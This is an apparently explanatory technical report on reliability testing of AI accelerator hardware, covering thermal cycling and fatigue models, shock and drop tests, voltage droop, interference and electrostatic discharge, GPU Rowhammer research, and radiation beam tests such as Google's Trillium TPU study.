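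A lid protects the dies, stiffens the package and spreads heat, but it also adds a second thermal interface, between the lid and the cooler. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the chip manufacturer TSMC on a large package with four processor dies and eight memory stacks. With one to two litres of water per minute, the package could shed 1.9–2.3 kilowatts with a lid and 2.5–3.0 kilowatts without one. Above four litres per minute, extra water made little difference in either case, because the thermal interface limited the cooling. Removing the lid improves cooling, but the package then needs stiffness from another source, such as a metal ring around its edge.

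Larger packages make the mismatch worse. According to *Heterogeneous Integration Technology Drives the Evolution of Co-Packaged Optics*, enlarging the chip module by a factor of 1.8 increased warpage by a factor of 2.2. Designers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 830 mm². TSMC reduced the warpage of a 5.5-reticle package by 30–45% with a compensating layer and a ring. Much bigger packages are under development, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warpage in a 240 by 240 mm sample that Intel exhibited in 2026.

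### Converting test cycles into years

The usual starting point is the Coffin–Manson relation, which links the number of cycles to failure, N, to the plastic strain in each cycle, Δε:

N = C × (Δε)⁻ⁿ

C and n are constants found by experiment. If strain is proportional to the temperature range of the cycle, C cancels and the acceleration factor is

AF = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)ⁿ

Suppose a package survives 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, a range of 165 °C, and its temperature varies by 60 °C in use. With an exponent of 2, the acceleration factor is (165/60)², or about 7.6. The test is equivalent to about 7,600 cycles of use, or about five years at four cycles a day.

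An accelerator in a data centre may run for weeks without being switched off, but its temperature changes whenever its workload pauses and resumes. The last column of the table so assumes a swing of 20 °C every ten minutes, rather than the four cycles a day that might suit a computer that is regularly switched on and off.

| Exponent | Cycles of 60 °C that 1,000 test cycles stand for | Duration at four a day | Duration with a 20 °C swing every ten minutes |
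|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4,600 | 3 years | 5 months |
| 2 | 7,600 | 5 years | 16 months |
| 2.5 | 12,500 | 9 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 20,800 | 14 years | 11 years |
| 4 | 57,200 | 39 years | 88 years |

The exponent matters more than anything else in the calculation. Engineers typically use a value near 2 for solder and about 3 to 9 for harder, more brittle materials, so it is risky to convert a whole package's test result with one exponent. For example, with an exponent of 2, the 700 cycles that UF-03 survived correspond to about four years at four cycles a day, but that exponent describes solder, and the cracks in Siliconware's packages were in epoxy and silicon.

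The basic formula also ignores time and peak temperature, although both affect creep. In 1969, Norris and Landzberg added a term for each:

AF = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)^1.9 × (f_use / f_test)^(1/3) × exp[1414 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here f is the number of cycles per day and T is the highest temperature in the cycle, in kelvin. The last term is an Arrhenius factor. The middle term lowers the acceleration factor because slow cycles in use give the solder more time to creep than fast cycles in a test. If the 165 °C test runs 24 cycles a day and the product runs four a day with a peak of 85 °C, the formula gives an acceleration factor of 5.6. The 1,000 test cycles then represent a little under four years of use.

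The constants above are for solder that contains lead. Other researchers have refitted them for lead-free solder, but Libot and Milesi (2025), in *A New Efficient Thermomechanical Reliability Model for Lead-Free Solder Joints*, advise against applying the results to other packages, boards or test conditions, because the constants depend on what was tested. They also cite two models for lead-free solder that predict its life from the energy it absorbs in each cycle. Doubling this energy halves the life in one model and divides it by six in the other, which is based on a single type of package.

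Testing under conditions close to normal use would avoid much of this uncertainty, but it takes too long for most products. Tu and Kummerl cycled 16 package types between 0 and 100 °C and also between 20 and 80 °C. The milder test ran for 9,792 cycles, and the whole programme took more than two years.

### Board-level cycling and Weibull plots

In board-level cycling, engineers solder packages to a circuit board and put the board in a chamber that alternates between two temperatures. JEDEC's JESD22-A104 standard defines the common ranges, including −55 to 125 °C (condition B), −40 to 125 °C (condition G) and 0 to 100 °C (condition J). Libot and Milesi changed the temperature by 10 °C per minute and held each extreme for between 15 minutes and two hours. With the shortest hold, a cycle spanning 180 °C takes about 66 minutes, so 1,000 cycles take a month and a half.

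The packages usually contain dummy chips that connect the solder joints in series, as a daisy chain, so a single break interrupts the whole circuit. Libot and Milesi measured each chain's resistance during the holds and counted a failure when it rose by 20% for five consecutive readings, following the industry standard IPC-9701A. This method detects cracked solder well, but a dummy chip may lack the fragile insulation of a real one. It also performs no calculations, so it cannot show whether a strained accelerator would compute wrong results.

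Engineers then fit the failures to a Weibull distribution:

F(N) = 1 − exp[−(N/η)^β]

F is the fraction of packages that have failed after N cycles. The characteristic life, η, is the number of cycles at which 63.2% have failed. The shape parameter, β, is the same as in the bathtub formula, and a higher β means the failures cluster more closely. A Weibull plot scales its axes so that this curve becomes a straight line with slope β. A bend in the line often means that the packages are failing by two different mechanisms.

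Comparing packages by characteristic life alone can be misleading. Slides from an IEEE event describe a test of a large mobile processor over 8,027 cycles between −40 and 85 °C. Six samples had glue along the package's edges and five did not. The fitted characteristic life was longer with glue (10,924 cycles, against 9,777 without), but the shape parameter was lower (9.0 against 15.4). As a result, the fits predict that 1% of packages fail by about 6,500 cycles with glue and 7,200 without. These early failures matter more for a fleet of thousands. With so few samples, and with both characteristic lives longer than the test, neither ranking is reliable.

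Texas Instruments says that board-level temperature cycling generally continues until at least 60–70% of samples have failed. Engineers can then measure lifetime, which they cannot do in an operating life test that every chip survives, and the estimate improves as more samples fail.

Chip Scale Review (2021) applied the method to a large package of the kind used for AI and networking, with its chips side by side on an interposer. The researchers soldered the packages to thick boards of more than 20 layers, cycled them between 0 and 100 °C and compared two configurations, one with a heat sink. The two differed clearly in time to failure. Neither the interposer nor the part of the substrate beneath the chips showed damage. To convert the results to three kinds of field use, the researchers computed the strain in the most stressed solder ball and used it in the Coffin–Manson relation. This is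 more accurate than assuming strain is proportional to the temperature range, although the exponent remains a source of error.

### Vibration, shock and drop

A single vibration strains solder far less than a temperature cycle does, but a board can go through millions of vibrations. In a random-vibration test, a table shakes the board at all frequencies within a band at once. For equipment mounted on a car's body, the standard ISO 16750-3 specifies a band of 10 to 1,000 hertz, a root-mean-square acceleration of 27.8 m/s² (2.8 g) and eight hours along each of three axes. A board bends most at its resonant frequency, and one with a resonance at 200 hertz would bend about 5.8 million times in eight hours. A heavy cooler changes both the resonant frequency and the load on the solder joints.

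Engineers use stress-based fatigue curves to predict how long solder will last under vibration. The Coffin–Manson relation is of little use for this because it describes plastic deformation, and the solder mostly springs back after each vibration. The stress-based curves have much higher exponents, so a small error in the assumed vibration level has a large effect on predicted life.

Drop tests deliver a few much harder blows. JEDEC's test for handheld products, JESD22-B111, typically applies a pulse of 1,500 g for half a millisecond. The change in speed equals that of a fall of about 1.1 metres that ends without a bounce. A cracked joint may open only for an instant while the board flexes, so slow resistance measurements would miss it. The test uses a fast detector and registers a failure when the daisy chain's resistance exceeds 1,000 ohms for at least a microsecond, and again in three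 of the next five drops.

The temperature of the solder during a shock may also matter, since solder is stiffer when cold. Häusler and colleagues at TU Dresden mounted nine small chips on a board and applied two-millisecond shocks of 130 g at −40 °C, room temperature and 125 °C until the joints failed, according to Semiconductor Packaging News' *Reliability Technologies to be Featured at 2025 Electronic Components & Technology Conference*. The joints cracked on both the chip side and the board side. However, each chip measured 2.9 by 4.9 mm, and a package with several hundred times that area and a heavy cooler would flex quite differently.

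### NVIDIA's notebook chips, 2008

Packages that pass their tests can still fail in use. In July 2008, NVIDIA warned investors of a charge of $150 million to $200 million for failures in notebook computers. Its filing for the quarter put the charge at $196 million, about 22% of that quarter's revenue. The charge covered repairs, returns and replacements arising from a "weak die/packaging material set" in some of its older graphics processors and chipsets.

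NVIDIA told analysts that only a small percentage of the chips with these materials had failed, but that notebooks were expensive to repair. In its quarterly report, as reproduced by DV Hardware, the company said that the products it was then shipping in volume used different materials.

The phrase "material set" leaves open whether the solder, the underfill or the bond between them broke. Thermal fatigue is a plausible explanation, since notebooks heat and cool often. If only a few chips in a hundred were weak, the small samples used in qualification could have included none of them.

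### The Blackwell production problem, 2024

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs had a production problem before they reached customers in volume. In August 2024, finance chief Colette Kress wrote that the company had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" (quoted in The Next Platform, 2024). A mask is the stencil that prints one layer of a chip, and yield is the share of manufactured units that work. Quartz reports that chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that "there were no functional changes necessary". Neither executive gave a physical cause for the problem in these statements.

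Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a TSMC packaging method that connects the dies through small silicon bridges embedded in an organic interposer. The older CoWoS-S method uses a single large slab of silicon, which becomes too brittle to handle at larger sizes. The analysts Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) wrote in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* that differences in thermal expansion between the dies, bridges, interposer and substrate could warp the package. They also reported rumours that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges and the GPU's top metal layers and bumps, and named this as a primary cause of a delay of several months. 3D InCites, a packaging trade publication, repeated the explanation but called it an allegation. A shortage of CoWoS-L capacity at TSMC also limited supply.

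The two accounts are compatible, since new top metal layers would require new masks but need not change what the chip does. But a mask change can fix many kinds of problem, so NVIDIA's statement doesn't confirm that thermal mismatch was the cause. NVIDIA described the Blackwell problem as a manufacturing one, and it mainly caused delays, whereas in 2008 the defective chips had already been sold and the company had to pay for repairs.

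Packages have since grown without an obvious loss of yield. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC is mass-producing CoWoS packages with 5.5-reticle interposers, up from 3.5 reticles in its first CoWoS-L in 2024, and that yields consistently exceed 98%. Yield measures the share of packages that work when they leave the factory, not how many temperature cycles they will survive.

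## Tests with interference, electrostatic discharge and supply noise

Electrical disturbances can disrupt or destroy a chip within nanoseconds, and engineers test for three kinds separately. Supply noise is the change in voltage a chip causes when it suddenly draws more or less current. Interference is energy from outside, such as a radio signal that a cable picks up. Electrostatic discharge is a sudden jump of charge between the chip and a person or machine, usually during assembly. In GPU memory, heavy use of one row of cells can also flip bits in a neighbouring row.

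### How a current step becomes a wrong result

Current flows from the voltage regulator to the transistors through the circuit board, the package and the metal grid on the die. This path has a resistance R and an inductance L, and the voltage lost along it is

ΔV = I × R + L × dI/dt

The first term is Ohm's law. The second arises because a change in current changes the magnetic field around the conductor, which induces a voltage that opposes the change. This voltage depends on how fast the current changes (dI/dt), not on how large the current is.

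Suppose an accelerator running at 0.8 V increases its current by 200 A in 10 ns, through a supply path with a resistance of 0.1 mΩ and an inductance of 1 pH. The resistance adds a voltage drop of 200 A × 0.1 mΩ = 20 mV, and the inductance adds 1 pH × 200 A / 10 ns = 20 mV. By the end of the step, the supply voltage at the chip has fallen by 40 mV, or 5%. A 1,000 W chip at 0.8 V draws 1,250 A, so a 200 A step is not extreme. If the same step took only 5 ns, the drop would be 60 mV.

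Engineers call such a brief dip a droop. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a rule-of-thumb tolerance of 5–10% around the nominal voltage, so the step in the example reaches the stricter limit of 5%.

A droop slows the logic. The delay formula given earlier for ageing, with a threshold of 0.30 V, shows that transistors become about 9% slower when the supply droops from 0.80 to 0.76 V. A path that normally takes 0.95 nanoseconds of a one-nanosecond clock period then takes 1.03 nanoseconds, so its result arrives too late. The droop does not damage the chip, and the same calculation may come out right a moment later. At a supply of 0.6 V, the same 40 mV droop would slow the transistors by 15%.

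*Faults That Fortify* (2026) describes the same mechanism in GPUs whose users lower the supply voltage to save power. Mild undervolting adds small random errors, which neural networks tolerate, while aggressive undervolting makes the arithmetic numerically unstable.

### Why AI workloads strain the supply

An accelerator's multipliers tend to start and stop together. In Graphcore's Colossus chip, for example, 1,472 cores work in parallel and switch billions of transistors at a time (James, *Graphcore Shows More WoW at ISSCC*). Training adds larger power swings, because the GPUs in a job wait for one another and then resume together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) attributes sudden steps in power to the phases in which GPUs combine their results, to checkpoints and to the synchronisation of large batches. Power can rise to nearly the hardware's rated maximum in under a millisecond.

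These steps can also make the supply oscillate, as energy moves back and forth between its inductance and its capacitors. The voltage then overshoots as well as droops, and the overshoot speeds up gate breakdown.

Newer packages make the problem harder. Intel's *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (2026) attributes larger resistive losses and droops partly to rising currents, and adds that stacking dies increases the current density. *ReVolt* (2026) simulated an accelerator made of several small dies that compute inside their memory. In the worst case, the voltage drooped by 39% while the accelerator ran the language model BERT, and the model lost accuracy. The simulated design activated its full computing array without the droop control needed to prevent this, so the result does not represent commercial chips.

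### Capacitors, droop detectors and clock stretching

Capacitors near the transistors supply current until the voltage regulator responds. Supplying 200 A for 10 nanoseconds takes 2 microcoulombs of charge, and delivering it with a voltage drop of no more than 40 mV requires 50 microfarads of capacitance. Space on the compute die is scarce, so Graphcore bonded a separate die full of capacitors to its accelerator. According to James, this reduced the voltage swing and allowed either a faster clock or lower power.

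Power-management software is too slow to help with the fastest droops. *Energy efficiency and power management techniques for AI accelerators* (Benini, 2026) describes a controller whose firmware adjusts voltages once every 125 microseconds. Chips therefore use dedicated circuits that detect a droop and lengthen the clock period until the voltage recovers, which gives late signals time to arrive.

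Real World Tech's *Adaptive Clocking in AMD’s Steamroller* describes an early commercial version of adaptive clocking in a general-purpose processor. AMD's measurements used a droop threshold of 2.5% and a clock stretch of 7%. The circuits took up about 0.2 mm², compared with 29.5 mm² for the two-core module they protected. In the 0.8 V example, a 7% stretch would compensate for about 33 mV of the 40 mV droop.

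The response to a voltage droop must also be fast. *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (Srinivas, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a circuit that changes the clock frequency within two cycles. At 1 GHz, two cycles take 2 nanoseconds, by which time the supply in the example has dropped by 24 mV. The clock therefore still needs some fixed margin to cover the start of a droop.

Dividing a chip into regions with their own clocks lets each region respond to its local voltage. Fojtik, Keller and colleagues at NVIDIA built a small accelerator with 19 such regions, which performed 10% better at the same voltage than a version with a single clock.

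### What recent measurements show

*Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) reports tests of a droop detector on a real chip, though not an accelerator. The detector compares two chains of buffers, one on the normal supply and one on a supply that the researchers control. When the controlled voltage falls far enough, its chain becomes slower than the other and the detector's outputs change. In a representative test, the researchers lowered this voltage to 1.0 V while the normal supply stayed at 1.4 V. This was a lenient test, because the 0.4 V difference is ten times the droop in the example above. The researchers also suspect a timing flaw in the detector's set-up, which was more apparent with a normal supply of 1.2 V. They have no fully satisfactory explanation for it.

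IBM Research's *Proactive Power Management Based Supply Regulation with Online Learning* describes a test chip that is closer to an AI accelerator. The 28-nanometre chip combined a processor and accelerators with a small neural network for managing voltage droops, a fast voltage converter and a circuit that learned from the workload. The worst droop shrank by 59%, and the chip throttled itself 48 times less.

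Most measurements on commercial GPUs are taken at the circuit board. *Bit2Watt* (2026) recorded the voltage and current of an NVIDIA RTX 3090 while it trained the language model GPT-2. The current fluctuated markedly, but the board's voltage stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the board's power supply coped well with the changing load, but a probe on the board cannot measure the voltage lost between the board and the transistors.

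Ordinary monitoring software misses fast changes in current. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that NVIDIA's standard tool, nvidia-smi, samples too slowly and under-reports peaks. For *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), researchers instead attached an oscilloscope and current probes to a workstation with an RTX 4090. For rack power supplies, Open Compute Project specifications limit the voltage deviation to about ±3% during prescribed load steps. Passing this test shows that the rack delivers steady power but doesn't establish whether the die receives it. Public measurements of voltage droop on the dies of commercial AI accelerators are scarce.

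### Interference from outside

The IEC 62132 standards cover a single chip's immunity to interference, and the IEC 61967 standards cover its emissions. In both, engineers mount the chip on a special test board and keep it running. In one common immunity test, they feed radio-frequency power into a pin through a capacitor, typically at 150 kHz to 1 GHz. At each frequency they raise the power until the chip malfunctions or the power reaches an agreed limit. They can also place the chip in a TEM cell, a small metal chamber that exposes it to a nearly uniform field. To test emissions, they use the same kind of cell to pick up the chip's own field, or they measure the noise voltage across a one-ohm resistor in its ground connection.

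These standards define how to measure, but the chip maker and its customer set the pass level. The standards classify immunity results by severity: the chip may work normally throughout, recover by itself, need a reset or suffer permanent damage.

Vehicle tests cover a complete component, such as a driver-assistance computer, together with its cables, which act as antennas. At 100 MHz the wavelength is three metres, so a 1.5-metre cable, half a wavelength long, picks up the radio wave well, whereas a chip package is far too small to do so.

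For the antenna test in ISO 11452, engineers lay the component and about 1.5 metres of cable above a metal table in a shielded room with absorbing walls. An antenna one metre away transmits at one frequency after another. In another version, a clamp around the cable induces current in it directly. Carmakers choose the field strength, often around 100 volts per metre, and decide how each function must behave during the test. They may require a braking function to work throughout but allow a display to flicker and recover.

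CISPR 25 reverses the arrangement, using the antenna and a receiver to measure what the component emits. Its limits protect radio and navigation receivers in the same vehicle and run from class 1 to class 5, the strictest. A component that meets these limits can still be vulnerable to interference.

During an immunity test, a neural processor might keep running and report no fault while occasionally misclassifying an image. Engineers will notice such errors only if they compare the outputs with known correct ones. Even then, a short test can miss them. If the processor handles 30 images a second and interference at a certain frequency corrupts one result in a thousand, one second of testing at that frequency has a 97% chance of producing no wrong results.

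ISO 11452 uses sustained signals at single frequencies, so pulses and discharges need other tests. Engineers usually test new components, whose shields and solder joints have not been exposed to years of vibration. Results for a single chip are hard to apply to a product because a different board changes how much interference reaches the pins. Suppliers generally share their results only with customers, and published immunity curves for named AI accelerators are rare.

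### Electrostatic discharge

The human-body test imitates a charged person touching a pin. The tester charges a 100-picofarad capacitor and discharges it into the chip through a 1,500-ohm resistor. At 1,000 volts, the current peaks at about 0.67 A and fades over a few hundred nanoseconds.

The charged-device test imitates a chip that has become charged, for example by sliding through a machine, and then touches metal. The tester lays the chip on a plate with its pins facing up, raises the chip's voltage and touches one pin with a grounded probe. No large resistor limits the current, so the charge escapes in about a nanosecond. A 50-picofarad package holds 12.5 nanocoulombs at 250 volts, which would give an average current of 12.5 amperes over one nanosecond. Larger packages store more charge at the same voltage, so the test is harsher for a large AI accelerator than for a small chip with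 the same voltage rating.

Common targets are about 1,000 volts for the human-body test and 250 volts for the charged-device test. Each test uses a few sample chips, which must still meet their full specification afterwards. The chips are switched off during both tests, so the tests can detect damage but not errors in a running calculation. A chip may also pass with insulation that the discharge has weakened, which can break down later.

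Clamps, usually diodes, protect a chip's pins by diverting electrostatic charge away from the transistors. Each clamp takes up space and adds capacitance, which slows signals and increases energy use. This is a serious drawback for the links between dies in one package, which need thousands of fast connections. At a spacing of 45 micrometres, for example, a square millimetre holds nearly 500 connections, leaving little room for clamps. Designers therefore use much smaller clamps on these links and accept a discharge tolerance of tens of volts or less.

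This is a reasonable compromise in a finished package, because nobody can touch the internal links. The links are at risk earlier, when machines pick up the bare dies and bond them together, so the factory has to keep charge to a minimum during those steps. Tests on the finished package reach only its outer pins and cannot measure how much discharge the links tolerate. Public data are also lacking on how many accelerator dies are lost to discharges.

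### Disturbance between neighbouring memory rows

Main memory stores bits as electric charges that slowly leak away, so it has to refresh every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it also slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, bits in those neighbouring rows can flip. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to access. As a defence, many memory chips track the most frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early.

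In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly opening nearby rows. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card whose GDDR6 memory sits in individual chips around the GPU, they found eight flipped bits across the four memory banks they tested. The most vulnerable bit flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row. They found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory. The A100 may still be vulnerable, because its memory has built-in error correction that can hide single flips.

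Flipping one bit in a single weight cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to 0.1%. This average uses the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were usually enough to find a flip that destroyed nearly all of the accuracy. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies such a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the lower-order bits had almost no effect.

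NVIDIA responded by recommending ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. AMD likewise pointed to the ECC available for its GDDR6 products on its *GPUHammer* page. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. ECC stopped the 2025 attack, which produced only single-bit flips.

Later attacks produced many more. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare their own results with those of four earlier attacks, all with ECC off:

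| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The figures for GPUThor are extrapolated from four banks per card, about 1% of the memory on the A6000. There are so many flips that some fall close enough together to defeat ECC, which on these cards can correct one flip and detect two in each 16-byte block. Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With a triple flip, ECC may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

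They then enabled ECC on the A6000 and caused about one detected unrecoverable error an hour. Each error made the card unusable until it was reset. They also gained full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that this takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers tested ECC only on the A6000 because their cloud provider did not let them enable it on the other three.

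Other cards showed no bit flips, including the RTX 4090, the L40 and the A30, which has high-bandwidth memory. The A10 also showed none, although it has GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable cards, so the type of memory alone does not determine the risk. The samples are small. According to the GPUHammer website, graphics memory is soldered in place, so researchers cannot swap modules to test many of them, as they can in ordinary computers.

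NVIDIA's new guidance from August 2026, as summarised by the research-computing consortium OSG (2026), recommends combining ECC with hardware isolation of the host's memory, monitoring error counts and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG warns against treating ECC as a complete defence and notes that a driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row opens.

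All these bit flips came from programs written to cause them, so they show that the memory can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary training or inference would trigger it.

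## Radiation tests in particle beams

Radiation can flip a bit anywhere in a chip. At ground level this is so rare that a laboratory watching one data-centre accelerator might wait around a thousand years for radiation to cause a single wrong result. Engineers therefore run chips in a beam of neutrons or protons, which can deliver centuries of natural exposure within seconds, and count the errors.

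### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of other particles. The neutrons in these showers flip bits in computers on the ground, according to Bustos, Rubio-Montero and colleagues, in *Response of HPC hardware to neutron radiation at the dawn of exascale*.

A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally it strikes a silicon nucleus and knocks it loose or breaks it apart. The loose nucleus or its fragments are charged, and they free electrons from the atoms along their path. Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 eV, so a fragment that deposits 1 MeV frees about 280,000 electrons, or 44 femtocoulombs of charge. A static memory cell on a modern chip holds its bit with roughly one femtocoulomb, so the bit can flip even if the cell collects only a few per cent of the freed charge.

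In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas and colleagues (2023) attribute such upsets to neutrons of 10 MeV or more and list registers and caches among the parts at risk. In the logic between registers, the collected charge causes a brief voltage pulse, which causes an error only if it reaches a register just as the register stores its input. One fragment can also flip several neighbouring cells, so memory designers often space out the bits of each word. Each word then contains only one flipped bit, which ECC can correct.

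Engineers call all of these single-event effects, because one particle is enough to cause them. Most do no lasting damage, but latch-up can. In latch-up, a particle opens a path for a large current between the supply and ground, which can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*, looked for latch-up in NVIDIA's TX2, a small computer for robots and drones. They found none, even with the chip at up to 80 °C and exposed to heavy ions, which deposit far more charge than protons.

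Total ionising dose wears a chip gradually. Charge collects in the insulating layers, shifts the transistors' threshold voltages and increases leakage. Dose is measured in rads, and one rad is 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram. Natural radiation on the ground delivers well under one rad a year, so dose matters mainly in space.

A proton beam delivers dose while it causes single events, so a chip that has spent hours in the beam may start failing from accumulated dose rather than from the latest particle. In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) avoided this by replacing each computer board with an unexposed copy once it had received its planned number of protons.

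### From error counts to FIT

A beam test measures a cross-section, σ, which is the number of events N divided by the fluence Φ, the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre:

σ = N / Φ

The result is an area. It can be pictured as the size of a target on the chip that causes an event every time a particle hits it. The target is tiny because nearly all particles pass through harmlessly. Multiplying the cross-section by the particle flux in normal use gives the number of events per hour, and a factor of a billion turns this into FIT:

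FIT = σ × flux × 1,000,000,000

The usual reference is New York City at sea level, where about 13 neutrons above 10 MeV cross each square centimetre per hour. ChipIR, a neutron source in Britain built to imitate the atmospheric spectrum, delivered about 3.5 million per second to the chips tested by Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*. One minute in that beam equals 1,844 years in New York. (The paper equates its 266 hours of irradiation with 258 billion years, but its own figures give 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.)

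A stronger beam produces more events but can distort the result. If a second particle strikes before the system has recovered from the first, the test records a combined effect that would hardly ever occur in normal use. In one proton test, a Linux board failed to boot several times in a row. Errors occurred every few minutes and booting took about a minute, so the beam may have kept interrupting the recovery.

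### Google's test of the Trillium TPU

Google has proposed running TPUs on satellites and tested whether its Trillium chip could survive there. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team put a running TPU in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the whole package evenly, including the compute die and the high-bandwidth memory stacks. The main heatsink blocked the top, so the protons came from below, through the chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board.

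The dose rate ranged from about 2 to 1,000 rad per minute. Google estimates that a well-shielded TPU in its planned orbit would receive 150 rad a year, which the beam could deliver in 75 minutes at the lowest rate or nine seconds at the highest.

The chip ran three kinds of tests. Some wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory and read them back, some mainly exercised the matrix units, and one ran a complete transformer, the type of network used in current language models. The memory tests recorded errors and kept running, while the others stopped at the first significant error.

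Dose was a minor problem. The high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the 750 rad expected in a five-year mission. Everything else tested kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose given to a single chip, and the team attributed no permanent failure to dose. These results are encouraging, but chips vary, and a beam delivers in hours or days a dose that would take a century to accumulate in orbit. Insulating layers can respond differently when the same dose arrives slowly.

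Single events were more frequent. When running complete workloads, the chip produced a silent data corruption about once every 17 rad, with averages between 14.4 and 20 rad depending on the workload. The high-bandwidth memory had a detected unrecoverable error about once every 44 rad, based on 203 events. The TPU system crashed only once every 5,000 rad, so silent data corruptions were roughly 300 times as frequent as crashes. The host server crashed more often than the TPU system, with its processor causing a crash or reboot about once every 450 rad and its memory about once every 400 rad.

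At one silent error per 17 rad, each chip in orbit would have about nine silent errors a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that this is about one error per three million inferences, at one inference per second, and consider it probably acceptable. They leave open how such errors would affect training. This matters for large training jobs because 16,384 of these chips in the same orbit would together produce a silent error about every four minutes. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test its hardware in orbit.

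The test method makes the calculated cross-sections uncertain. The protons lost energy on their way to the die, so they arrived with a range of energies below 67 MeV, along with neutrons and other particles from collisions in the heatsink. The team calculated cross-sections by assuming that 1 rad corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, a figure that suits protons at full energy. Slower protons each deposit more energy, so if the quoted doses are those at the die, fewer protons caused the errors than the team assumed, and the true cross-sections are somewhat higher.

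The evidence for where the errors began is indirect. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute the silent errors mainly to the core logic and on-chip memory, because wrong results appeared without an error report from the high-bandwidth memory. This is plausible, but ECC can miss errors when several bits flip together, as the GPUThor attack showed on graphics cards. The team could not count the errors that ECC corrected in the high-bandwidth memory because the firmware reports them only above a vendor-set threshold.

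The 203 memory errors also occurred over a total exposure of nearly 9,000 rad. If only a few chips shared that exposure, some of the errors may have come from memory already affected by the accumulated dose.

### The same chip at ground level

The Trillium measurements can also give a rough failure rate for a data centre. For silent corruption, the reported cross-section is 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip. Multiplied by 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour and by a billion, this gives 78 to 117 FIT. The table applies the same calculation to the other events and to a cluster of 16,384 chips, the size of the Llama 3 job:

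| Event | Beam dose per event | Cross-section (cm² per chip) | Rate at sea level | Average interval for 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4–20 rad | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 80–120 FIT | 3–5 weeks |
| Unrecoverable error in high-bandwidth memory | 44 rad | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 FIT | 9 weeks |
| Crash of the TPU system | 5,000 rad | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 FIT | More than 20 years |

This calculation uses protons in place of neutrons. The substitution is common because above roughly 50 MeV the two collide with nuclei in much the same way. At lower energies, electric repulsion keeps many protons away from the nucleus, so they cause fewer upsets than neutrons would. Very slow protons cause more, because they ionise silicon strongly enough to flip some modern memory cells directly. The Trillium die received a mixture of energies, so it is hard to say which effect was larger.

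The estimate also leaves out thermal neutrons, which have very little energy but can split boron atoms in a chip and release charged fragments. *Radiation-Induced Soft Error Assessment of a Multithreaded MobileNet CNN Model* (2025) compared high-energy and thermal neutrons on an edge processor running an image-recognition network, and recorded more events from thermal neutrons. The error rate also rises with altitude. In Denver, at about 1,600 metres, the neutron flux is three to four times that of New York, which would shorten the interval between silent errors to about a week.

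For the 54 days of Llama 3 training, the estimate would predict about two silent errors from radiation across 16,384 chips. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in that period. Many radiation errors would change a training run too little for anybody to notice, so radiation probably explains at most a minority of the six, although the estimate and Meta's count describe different chips. Defective chips are a likelier cause of the rest.

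### Vision models on small accelerators

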